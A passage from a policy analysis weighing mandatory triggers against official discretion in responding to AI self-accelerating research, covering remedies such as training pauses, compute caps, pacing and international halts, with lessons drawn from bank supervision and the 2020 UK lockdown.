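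*Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World* (Galperti 2015) gives some support to this division of labor. It extends the savings model to people who also choose among many goods, and who are biased about how much to spend in total but not about how to divide the spending. If the bias is strong, the best policy is a single minimum on savings, with no limits on particular goods, but if it is weak, limits on particular goods also help. By analogy, a legislature that expects officials to do far too little, but trusts their judgment about remedies, should set one overall minimum and leave the mix of remedies to them. The paper mostly compares policies made of caps and minimums, so a more complicated policy might do better.

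The advantage of a duty to act depends on why officials would otherwise hold back. Suppose the right remedy does 100 units of good and the wrong one does 60 units of harm. Suppose also that officials fail to act 20% of the time, in exactly the cases where they would have picked the wrong remedy. Leaving them discretion then produces an average net benefit of 80, while forcing them to act produces 68. The duty makes things worse because it overrides well-founded doubt as if it were bias. If the wrong remedy did more than 400 units of harm, four times the benefit of the right one, forcing officials to act would be worse than having no response at all.

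### Estimating the bias

A legislature would have to infer b from how officials have behaved in other fields and from the pressures they are likely to face, and it could easily be wrong. In the first example, a minimum response still works fairly well despite such errors. If the legislature expects a bias of 2 and sets the minimum at 4, but the official turns out to have no bias, the average loss is 0.44, compared with 0 under full discretion and 3 under the fixed rule.

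Suppose the legislature thinks a bias of 0 and a bias of 2 are equally likely. The best minimum is then 2 plus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 3.4. This is higher than the 3 that would be best if the bias were certain to be 1, because large biases do disproportionate harm. The expected loss is 1.24, compared with 2 under full discretion.

Economists disagree somewhat about what uncertainty over an agent's bias implies for discretion. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a paper on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, the principal should set the same limit for every agent if the harm from errors rises steeply enough. Work by He and colleagues shows that a principal who knows only the largest possible bias, and wants to limit the worst case, should plan for that bias. Alonso, Gan and Hu, in *Robust Delegation*, also look at worst cases but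 find that not knowing the agent's preferences can justify more discretion, even over actions that would never be best for the principal. Uncertainty about the bias therefore doesn't clearly favor either discretion or automatic triggers.

The model's results also depend on the assumption that officials fall short by the same amount in every case. If race pressure grows with the speed of the acceleration, officials will fall furthest short when the danger is greatest. A minimum helps in mild cases but doesn't bind in severe ones. With a bias of 1 and a right strength of 8, for example, the official chooses 7 with or without a minimum of 3. If an official always does half of what is needed, full discretion loses 7 on average, and a fixed response of 5 does better than any minimum low enough to leave the official a real choice. This kind of bias is the strongest argument for a fully automatic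 response.

### False alarms, empty remedies and overreaction

The first example also leaves out the possibility that the right response is to do nothing. A trigger might fire because a company changed how it counts AI contributions to its research. If one alarm in ten were false, and officials could tell, a minimum of 3 would add 0.9 to the average loss by forcing them to respond anyway. With a bias of 1, it would save only 0.2 in the genuine cases. At that bias, no minimum is worth having once more than about 3% of alarms are false. With a bias of 2, a small minimum can still reduce the average loss until a quarter of alarms are false. A mandatory response is therefore worth having only if the trigger is reliable or officials would otherwise do much less than they should.

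Officials who must act but would rather not may choose the weakest remedy the law permits, such as requesting a report they will not use. In the example with two remedies, if this weakest remedy is worth nothing and officials choose it more than 29% of the time, the duty to act is worth less than the fixed remedy. Requiring a minimum strength would rule it out, but only if somebody can measure strength across different kinds of remedy. Comparing a 30% cut in computing power with a 50% cut is easy, but it is much harder to say whether moving automated researchers to an isolated network is stronger or weaker than either.

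Officials may instead be biased toward responding too strongly. Amador and colleagues apply their result to governments that want to spend more than citizens would like, where the remedy is a cap on spending. An official who always responds 1 point too strongly would never choose less than 3, so a minimum of 3 would change nothing, while a ceiling of 7 would reduce the average loss from 1 to 0.78. Winter and Bullock's worry that a government might use emergency powers against its opponents concerns this kind of official. A legislature worried about both biases can set a minimum and a ceiling in the same law and let officials choose any response within that range.

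## What would stop AI self-acceleration, and how much will be known when a trigger fires?

In the delegation model, discretion is useful only to the extent that officials will have learned about the remedies by the time the trigger fires. For AI self-acceleration, how much they will have learned depends on how the candidate remedies affect the feedback loop and how anyone could find out whether they work.

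### The strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the feedback loop into three steps that researchers could measure separately. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, one for each step:

strength = (capability gained from better algorithms) × (research effort gained from more capable models) × (better algorithms gained from research effort).

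Each number is how many percent the result rises when its cause rises by 1%. As with r, progress accelerates if their product is above 1, even if the company adds no chips or staff.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the strength of the loop reaches 1 when each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, raises research effort by 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at the company reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to 9% per point, so the strength of the loop would be about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is probably rising.

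Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the odds that progress accelerates without new chips or staff close to even, at 49% of simulations. For that to happen, AI systems must take over more research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to humans hold up the research. They must also do more work per unit of computing power on the tasks they already perform, because otherwise companies spread the same chips over more work as the range of tasks grows.

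A remedy can slow AI research without weakening the feedback loop that accelerates it. A company that loses half its chips does less research, but its progress may still accelerate from the slower start. In Tadepalli's model, the amount of computing power doesn't affect whether an explosion eventually happens, so a fixed cap on it would only postpone one. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage of either could weaken the loop.

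### A pause on large training runs

A pause on large training runs would let researchers keep improving their algorithms but stop companies from using those algorithms to train large new models that are more capable.

Such a pause would probably cover only training runs above some amount of computing power. The computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time. The regulator would have to cut the limit by about two-thirds every year to keep the permitted capability constant.

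Most research also takes place outside these runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. During a pause, a company could move that tenth to experiments, collect a year of improvements and use them all in its first run afterwards. Users and regulators would face a sudden threefold jump in efficiency instead of a gradual rise.

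*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report by the research organization Forethought, identifies fixed computing power and the months it takes to train a model as two major obstacles to such an explosion. It finds plausible workarounds for both. If companies learned to improve a model without a long training run, they could also avoid a pause that covered only long runs.

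If the pause turned out to be unnecessary, it would have delayed better models for the public and new models for safety researchers to study.

### A cap on computing power for research

A cap on computing power for research would limit the experiments that turn ideas into better algorithms. Unlike a training pause, it would cover the work that took up most of OpenAI's research budget. Researchers disagree about how much difference it would make.

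*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the computing power used in the experiments that its inventors published. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight graphics chips.

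About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the computing power used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, AI chips introduced in 2022. Nine needed almost no computation, because they made an existing calculation more efficient and could be checked without training a model. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

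A cap might do more in future, because hardware requirements are growing. If the past trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett also counts only published successes, which leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and everything that companies keep secret. But researchers who knew they had little computing power would use it more carefully.

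The count also treats every innovation as equally valuable, although a few account for most of the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small language models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements had each reduced the computing power needed by less than half. The researchers also trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that the Transformer replaced, at various sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

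Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to early Transformers increased computing efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data increased it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The team infers that limits on computing power may substantially slow algorithmic progress, nearly the opposite of Barnett's conclusion.

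The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett measured the compute needed to invent something and Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute needed to benefit from it. The Transformer's inventors would have stayed well within either of Barnett's caps. But a company restricted to small models would have gained perhaps 8-fold from the Transformer instead of several hundredfold, and might have overlooked it because its advantage in small tests was modest. So a cap on experiments would probably be more effective if combined with a limit on training runs.

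The study by Gundlach and colleagues is weak evidence about how today's companies would fare under a cap. They extrapolate a long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters to the largest of 2023, and their study ends before the recent growth of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

The effect of a cap also depends on whether more research labor can make up for fewer experiments. A larger workforce might design experiments well enough to need fewer of them. But every promising idea might eventually need a large test, no matter how good the researchers are.

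Suppose a company loses half the computing power for its experiments while new AI systems multiply its research labor by ten. If labor and experiments are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, its effective research effort falls by half. If one can easily replace the other, the effort may rise.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to determine which is closer to the truth by studying how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more computing power per employee, which suggests that computing power and labor can replace each other. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and any value above 1 means that the two are substitutes. With an elasticity of 2.58 and equal weight on labor and experiments,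 the company in the example would end up with about four times its earlier research effort.

But the leading models also grew over those years, so a realistic experiment became more expensive even though chips became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the leading models, instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

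Neither estimate is secure, since both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much for research as for training in 2024. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect the results, but a change in the ratio over time would.

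*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also from Forethought, quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. Epoch AI noted that inputs in other parts of the economy often complement each other, and thought this was some evidence that they do in AI too.

Whether labor and experiments are complements or substitutes affects both the danger and the remedy. If they are complements, Whitfill and Wu consider an intelligence explosion implausible without additional computing power. A cap on experiments would still slow progress, because companies would otherwise keep buying chips. If they are substitutes, an explosion is possible, and a cap that covers only experiments does little to prevent it.

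A broader cap would avoid part of this problem. AI researchers also run on chips, so a limit on all computing power for research would restrict their labor as well as their experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, cutting both labor and experiments in half also cuts research effort in half, whether the two are substitutes or complements. Progress would be slower, though it might still accelerate. But the regulator would have to distinguish research from answering customers' requests, which may run on the same kinds of chips.

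If the cap was not needed, it would have slowed safety research along with everything else and helped competitors it did not cover. It could also make later limits harder to enforce. Barnett thinks strong caps could plausibly turn researchers toward innovations that take less computing power to develop and suit smaller models.

### Limits on using AI for AI research

Governments could also restrict how companies use AI systems in their own research. This would limit how much more capable models add to research effort, so it targets self-acceleration more directly than a training pause or a cap does. A full ban would slow research to the pace that human researchers can manage without AI.

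A partial limit would have to be strict. Tadepalli's model gives the most research that humans and AI systems could do together if AI systems had unlimited computing power but humans had to perform a fixed share h of the tasks. Relative to what the humans could do alone, this maximum is

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily work on one task can make up for work on another. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6. If the law reserved half of all research tasks for humans, research capacity could grow about sixfold. If it reserved a tenth, capacity could grow about 370-fold. A permanent share for humans would eventually end the acceleration in this model, but a small share would end it far too late.

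Companies could also comply in name only, by having an employee approve decisions that an AI system had made. It is also hard to say what counts as AI research, since an engineer may use the same coding assistant for a billing system and a training experiment in one afternoon. A regulator might look at computing power instead. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It evidently tracks this share, but the share doesn't show what the code was for.

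An unnecessary limit would also take AI systems away from work that makes AI safer. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. An exemption for safety research would keep this work going, but companies could then label other research as safety work.

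### Pacing by moving resources

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the companies were close to fully automating their research and that this would create serious risks, but they gave no detailed justification and did not explain what pacing would involve.

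IFP proposed a definition of pacing in a report that August. Pacing would begin with a careful analysis of which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff out of that activity. The company could shift both to bringing existing AI systems to more users, developing new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer or makes society better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

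This remedy reduces the research effort that goes into better algorithms without shutting anything down. IFP says that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. If the remedy turned out to be unnecessary, less would be lost than with a pause, because the computing power would still have done something useful. But faster progress might have brought new medicines and economic growth sooner.

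But resources moved into deployment can flow back into research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop in which more useful AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce more capable AI. A company that moved half its research chips to serving paying customers might be able to afford a larger research cluster a year later. Safety research can also contribute to the loop if it makes models more reliable and therefore better at research.

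IFP leaves open which activities pacing should cover, and whether the criterion should be their speed or the kind of capability they develop. It also leaves open where the freed resources should go, whether the government should influence that choice, and how long policymakers would have to decide if progress is exponential. It wants a federal agency to work out guidelines in advance. The definition also doesn't specify how large the incentives must be. A company that expects an enormous advantage from automated research might turn down a large subsidy, and the policy would then work only if the government could compel the company to comply.

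### An international halt

A halt that bound every country with advanced AI could interrupt every step of the loop. It would also address race pressure, which the other remedies may make worse if only one country adopts them. IFP estimates that Chinese and open models usually trail the leading ones by about eight months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, an eight-month American halt would eliminate that lead.

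Each government would need to know that the others were complying, and the technology for that is immature. IFP describes several approaches:

- Meters in a data center could record its power use and other limited data, from which inspectors could infer what kind of work the chips were doing.
- Secure mechanisms built into chips could help to confirm particular claims about how they had been used.
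- Inspectors could automatically rerun a small sample of the computations to check them against what the operator had declared.
- An AI system trusted by both sides could examine confidential records, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on such methods, and most of the promising methods have no working prototype yet. IFP proposes a pilot data center whose work outsiders could fully verify, and a competition in which teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected. Test equipment is expensive, since one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million.

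Even perfect meters would not reveal an undeclared data center. Intelligence agencies would have to search for such sites using satellite images, informants and records of chip sales. Barnett's results also suggest that a country could keep improving its algorithms during a halt with fairly little hardware, then use the improvements when the halt ended or collapsed.

A government that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to accept large-scale inspections or the closure of data centers. IFP warns that, without better verification, pacing could amount to pausing. An unnecessary halt would therefore do more harm than any other unnecessary remedy here, since it might stop beneficial uses of AI worldwide as well as the research. Limits within one country are easier to enforce because a government can threaten its own companies with legal action.

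### What monitoring could settle

Some of today's uncertainty would disappear if companies disclosed more. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would most like to know:

- how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient inside the companies
- how each company divides its research spending among people, data, experiments and the running of AI systems
- how much AI systems contribute to research, for instance their share of technical advances.

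They found no data at all on how much of their research spending companies devote to running AI systems.

The rate at which algorithms become more efficient may matter most to whether an explosion occurs. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning this rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, and learning everything else would resolve 24%. Resolving the remaining 31% would require learning both. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

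But monitoring may not produce a single agreed number. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency depends on the older design used for comparison. In their extrapolation, the same series of models improves by 63% a year compared with the LSTM and not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. A law that used algorithmic efficiency as its trigger would have to specify that older design, and the choice could determine whether the trigger ever fired.

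Observers already disagree about whether progress has sped up. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent Mythos models began a faster trend, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speedup. More data would probably settle this within a few model generations, but it won't help officials much unless somebody collects it before the trigger fires. IFP notes that companies have no legal duty to disclose most of it.

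Data of this kind mainly show whether acceleration is happening and how strong it is, and give less guidance on the remedy. Spending records could prevent some mistakes, for example by showing that a training pause would cover only a tenth of a company's research. But records from when companies had plenty of computing power don't show how they would respond to a shortage.

### What only a trial could settle

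Staff, chips and models have all grown together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Waiting another two years while they keep growing together would only add more observations like the ones Whitfill and Wu already have. An intervention would make the effects easier to separate, because it changes one of the three while the others stay the same.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies run such experiments themselves. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare the teams' progress. Varying the amount of AI labor instead of human labor would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, though their answers would only be guesses.

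A government could arrange a similar trial by limiting computing power for some teams at each company for three months. In the previous section's example with two equally likely remedies, the right one was worth 100 to society and the wrong one −60. Suppose that officials who had only watched the industry would pick the right remedy 60% of the time, and that a trial would raise this to 80%. The expected value of acting would rise from 36 to 68, so the trial would be worth holding if its drawbacks came to less than 32. If the wrong remedy were worth 20 instead of −60, the gain would be only 16. An early trial is therefore most valuable when the wrong remedy would do the most harm, which is also when defenders of discretion have the strongest reason to delay a decision.

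A trial needs careful design to show anything. If a cap reduced the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to twofold, the difference in efficiency after three months would be only about 11%. Existing estimates vary so much that nobody could detect this difference in a whole company's progress. Comparing many teams would give a clearer answer.

A small trial of a cap could still mislead, because teams under the cap might borrow results from teams without one. Companies that opposed a cap would have a reason to make the trial's results look bad. Some innovations show their value only at large scale, so a small trial might also miss the main effect of a large cap.

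By waiting, officials would learn some things that they couldn't learn from a trial, including what more capable systems do, which risks are real, and whether progress is slowing on its own. They would still learn these things while running a small trial, because the rest of the industry would carry on as before.

### What will stay uncertain, and what delay costs

Some questions will remain open when the trigger fires. Nobody can say in advance whether the next important innovation will need a huge experiment or eight chips. A trial inside one country can't show whether a rival government would keep an agreement, or whether companies would move their research abroad to escape a permanent limit. And if a government intervenes and no disaster follows, nobody will know for certain whether the intervention prevented one. By Brainard's reasoning, this uncertainty can justify a milder response,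 but it doesn't justify waiting, because waiting won't resolve it.

Delay is costly even if progress doesn't speed up. If a measure of capability doubles every four months, six months of deliberation multiply it by

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8.

METR's time horizon, one such measure, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Tadepalli reports that it has doubled every four to seven months. If the best model's time horizon were 16 hours when the trigger fired, then after six months of deliberation the best model's would be about 45 hours at the faster rate and 29 hours at the slower one.

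These figures assume a steady pace, which self-acceleration would disrupt. If the first doubling took four months and the second took two, the measure would quadruple in the same six months. But a model that can handle tasks four times as long isn't necessarily four times as dangerous.

The timing of a trial therefore matters as much as its design. If the government waits until the trigger fires to start its three-month trial, the measure will have grown by a factor of about 1.7 before the results arrive, even at the steady pace. Completing the trial beforehand would give officials the results when they need them.

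## Do officials with discretion act too late in other fields?

No government has yet had to respond to AI self-acceleration, but bank supervisors and health ministers have often had to decide when to act against a growing danger. We can use their records to test the claim that officials who are free to wait will wait too long. Lateness alone doesn't prove a bias toward waiting, because some officials act late only because they didn't see the danger. A duty to act can move officials who see the danger and hold back, but it does little for those who miss it if the trigger relies on the same poor information.

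### Insolvent savings institutions

American savings and loan associations took short-term deposits and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages that lasted decades. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and by 1982 hundreds of them owed more than their assets were worth. Their supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, mostly let them stay open. It lowered the minimum capital requirement and allowed accounting methods that made weak institutions look solvent. This kind of leniency is called *forbearance*.

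Deposit insurance made forbearance (letting insolvent institutions stay open) expensive. Suppose an institution owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth 99, so closing it would cost the insurance fund 1. If it stays open, its owners might back a property venture that is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 14. The venture loses 2 on average, but the owners keep 9 if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails. The fund pays nothing if the venture succeeds and 15 if it fails, so waiting raises the fund's average cost from 1 to 7.5. Even so, a supervisor who waits has an even chance of appearing to have made the right decision.

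In 1983, closing the insolvent institutions would have cost roughly $25 billion. Between 1986 and 1995, the authorities closed more than 1,000 institutions at a total cost of about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Delay doesn't explain the whole difference, because some institutions that failed later were solvent in 1983 and then lost money on risky loans or in regional property crashes. Still, the supervisors held back from closing many institutions they knew were insolvent.

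They also had a practical reason to hold back. The insurance fund had only about $6 billion in 1983, far too little to pay the depositors of every insolvent institution. A law requiring immediate closure would have run into the same shortage unless Congress had also supplied the money.

Forbearance worked out better for the largest American banks in the same decade. After Mexico announced in 1982 that it could not make its debt payments, several of these banks might have been insolvent if supervisors had made them write down their loans to developing countries at once. Supervisors gave them years to build reserves, and most survived. The banks' underlying businesses still made money, whereas many savings institutions lost more the longer they stayed open.

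### Required steps at fixed capital levels

In 1991, Congress responded to the savings and loan losses with a law requiring *prompt corrective action*. The law sorts banks by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A bank that falls below the minimum must submit a plan to restore its capital, and the law limits its growth and its payments to shareholders. The restrictions tighten as capital falls further. Once a bank's tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets, regulators must generally close or take control of it within 90 days, unless they document why another course would be better.

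In 2010 Congress ordered the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, to study how the law had affected the insurance fund and whether other financial indicators could help regulators spot trouble, according to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*. The GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the process after 2007 and then failed caused a loss to the fund. As a share of assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had not gone through it.

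The comparison can't show what would have happened without the law. Some banks raised new capital to stay above the thresholds, and they don't appear among the failures. Regulators also told the GAO that the process made closures more orderly. But the report identified a basic weakness in triggers based on capital. A bank's loans can go bad for a year or more before its accounts show the loss, so such a trigger may fire when little capital is left to save. Earnings, the quality of loans and heavy exposure to one sector gave earlier warnings.

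Regulators had often seen those warnings. Most of the failed banks had been on a watch list for more than a year, but the GAO found that regulators did not consistently follow up with enforcement. The capital trigger had replaced discretion only in the last stage of a bank's decline, so officials could still hold back earlier.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 also involved both slow officials and a late trigger. In its review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew larger and more complex, and that when they did identify weaknesses, they didn't do enough to get them fixed. Supervisors had noted clear mismanagement months before the collapse, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*.

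The steps required by the 1991 law never took effect because the bank still counted as well capitalized. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, but accounting rules let it record the bonds it planned to keep at roughly what it had paid. At the end of 2022, the unrecorded loss was about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's equity. Depositors then withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. An official with discretion could have acted on the bond losses, which could not set off a trigger tied to reported capital.

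According to KQED, the review also blames policy changes adopted in 2019, which exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a cultural shift that made supervisors less assertive. This evidence is weaker. Michael Barr, who led the review, had replaced the official who oversaw those changes, so he was criticizing his predecessor's policy as well as his own staff. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bank regulation blogger bankregblog calls the review's conclusions about the supervisors' stance its most interesting but also its "most nebulous".

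Officials can also be lenient in how they let banks calculate their capital. In 2011 the European Banking Authority made a group of banks raise their capital ratios. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020) finds that these banks used leeway in the calculation to report higher ratios without a matching increase in equity or a reduction in risk. They did so more in countries where lending was likely to tighten, which suggests that national authorities tolerated the practice to protect their economies in the short term. This inference is indirect, since nobody observed the authorities making that choice.

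### A capital buffer that officials may raise

Bank failures are extreme cases. The *countercyclical capital buffer* provides broader evidence because dozens of countries have it and review it regularly, whether or not anything goes wrong. It is extra capital that banks must build up when credit grows too fast and may use in a downturn. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international banking standards, introduced it in 2010 in response to the financial crisis.

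The committee supplied a formula as a starting point but left the decision to national authorities. Let g be the gap, in percentage points, between the ratio of private credit to national income and its long-run trend. The suggested buffer, as a percentage of banks' risk-weighted assets, is

- 0 if g is below 2
- 0.3125g − 0.625 if g is between 2 and 10
- 2.5 if g is above 10.

A gap of 6 points, for example, gives a buffer of 1.25%.

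Most authorities left the countercyclical capital buffer at zero. In *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, Edge and Liang (2020) count 55 countries that had set up a framework for using the buffer, of which 14 had it above zero in 2019. In *The countercyclical capital buffer*, Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) report that 15 of 33 advanced economies had announced a positive rate by the end of that year, eight of them at 2% or more. The United States had never raised its buffer.

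Some officials attribute such delays to timidity. Lagaria, of the Bank of Greece, writes in *Releasable and Non-Releasable Capital Buffers in the European Union* (2021) that "a general inaction bias prevailed" among EU countries before the pandemic. When Covid-19 struck, authorities had little capital to release, and the European Central Bank (2023) notes that most of the relief had to come from measures not designed for the purpose.

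But a buffer of zero isn't necessarily a mistake. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) reports that many countries had a negative credit gap between 2015 and 2019, and that other indicators showed no excessive credit growth. The evidence that authorities in those countries were supposed to use gave them no reason to act. The pandemic exposed the lack of capital, but no measure of lending would have predicted a pandemic.

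Officials sometimes set higher buffers than the formula suggested. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer found that Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, the United Kingdom and several other countries set positive buffers when their credit gaps were far below zero. The Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hong Kong and Sweden were among those that at times set lower buffers than the formula gave. If inaction bias alone explained the departures from the formula, they would all have been in the same direction.

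### Would the formula have done better?

Döme and Sigmund calculate that strict use of the formula before the 2008 crisis would have given European banks about €289 billion of extra capital by 2006. Governments later spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions in the EU. This is the best evidence here for a mechanical rule, but it makes the formula look better than it should. The Basel Committee wrote the formula after the crisis, when it already knew which indicators would have given a warning. A European total can also hide a shortage in one country that is offset by a surplus in another.

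After the crisis, the same formula might have kept officials from acting. The Bundesbank's *On the reference indicator for determining the Basel III countercyclical capital buffer* (2019) explains that the statistical filter used to estimate the trend gives most weight to credit cycles of up to 30 years, so the formula could miss another crisis if it built up within ten or fifteen years. In early 2018, the American credit gap was still strongly negative even though lending had recovered. Officials who want to wait can cite such a reading, so the formula may encourage the inaction bias it was meant to prevent.

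Researchers disagree about what authorities respond to instead. Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, conclude that authorities follow house prices and bad loans. Döme and Sigmund find that neither the formula nor the other indicators recommended in Europe explain the decisions, and that the most important factor is whether a country has chosen to keep a positive buffer in normal times. They point out that Herz and Keller studied only countries that had used the buffer at some point, which leaves out the authorities most prone to inaction bias.

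If banks hold a standing capital buffer in normal times, officials don't need to recognize a boom early. Britain had planned for a buffer of about 1% and raised the target to about 2% in December 2019. Many other countries have adopted such buffers since the pandemic. These authorities used their discretion to make inaction safer. If they do nothing when the next shock approaches, banks will already have capital that the authorities can release.

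### Elections, committees and the direction of action

Better evidence for a bias comes from comparing the same regulators at different times. *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation* (Müller, 2019) examines changes in financial regulation before 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014. Regulators were less likely to tighten rules on mortgages and consumer credit as an election approached, especially during booms, when tightening is most useful. The pattern was stronger when the election result was uncertain.

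Müller's results fit pressure from politicians who wanted to please voters better than two other explanations. He found no sign that regulators were just waiting for the new government's economic policy to become clear, and no evidence that lobbying by banks explained the pattern. He also found no clear sign that regulators made up for the missing tightening after the election, so a delay could become permanent.

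Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025), in *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation*, reproduced Müller's published results using the original data and code. That makes a calculation error unlikely, though it doesn't prove that elections cause the delay. The pattern was weaker for broad measures that apply to all lending. The countercyclical buffer is a broad measure, and the data end in the year it took legal effect in Europe, so Müller's results can't be applied to it directly.

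Officials' reluctance to act seems to depend on who decides. Edge and Liang found that countries whose financial stability committees had the strongest governance were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest. The strongest committees had a legal basis, a chair, a voting process, and the power to act or to make a formal recommendation. Committees with fewer member agencies also acted more often. Gischer and Herz describe the buffer in Germany, where three institutions had to agree, as late and small.

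Countries that care more about financial stability may both create stronger committees and raise their buffers, in which case the committees wouldn't be the cause of the higher buffers. Edge and Liang tried to account for this by controlling for each country's losses in the previous crisis, but those losses are only a rough measure of concern. Edge and Liang also take no position on whether raising the buffer was right, so a committee that acts three times as often could be correcting a bias or acting too readily.

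When Covid-19 arrived, the same authorities quickly lowered their buffers. By the time Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer wrote, every country in their sample with a positive buffer except Luxembourg had reduced it, usually to zero. Officials who had hesitated to impose a cost on banks and borrowers in good times readily removed one in a crisis. The bias is therefore against measures whose costs are visible now and whose benefits are uncertain and come later, rather than against action in general.

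In *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision*, a legal study of the same problem in the EU, Schammo (2019) warns against treating all such hesitation as a fault. An official may wait because more information is coming or because a measure would cause irreversible losses. But the danger may be irreversible too, which is a reason to act first and learn afterwards. Inaction is also harder to observe than action, so outsiders often can't tell whether an official weighed the choice or avoided it.

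### The British lockdown of 2020

An epidemic resembles AI self-acceleration more than a credit boom does, because it grows exponentially and can spread faster than officials decide what to do. In early 2020, experts also disagreed about the remedy, including whether a lockdown would work, how long people would obey one, and whether it would only postpone the deaths.

The British government advised people to isolate and keep their distance on 16 March 2020 and announced a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025 the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged the response "too little, too late". According to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), it called February 2020 "a lost month" and noted that Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired none of the government's emergency meetings that month.

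Using modelling, the Inquiry estimated that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England during the first wave by about 23,000, or nearly half. One week can matter this much because, if infections double in that time, starting the same measures a week earlier halves the outbreak they have to contain.

According to the summary in NEN's *COVID verdict*, the Inquiry also reported that the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory restrictions had come sooner. Delay therefore affected the choice of remedy as well as the death toll, because by the time ministers considered a lockdown, the weaker options they might have preferred no longer seemed sufficient.

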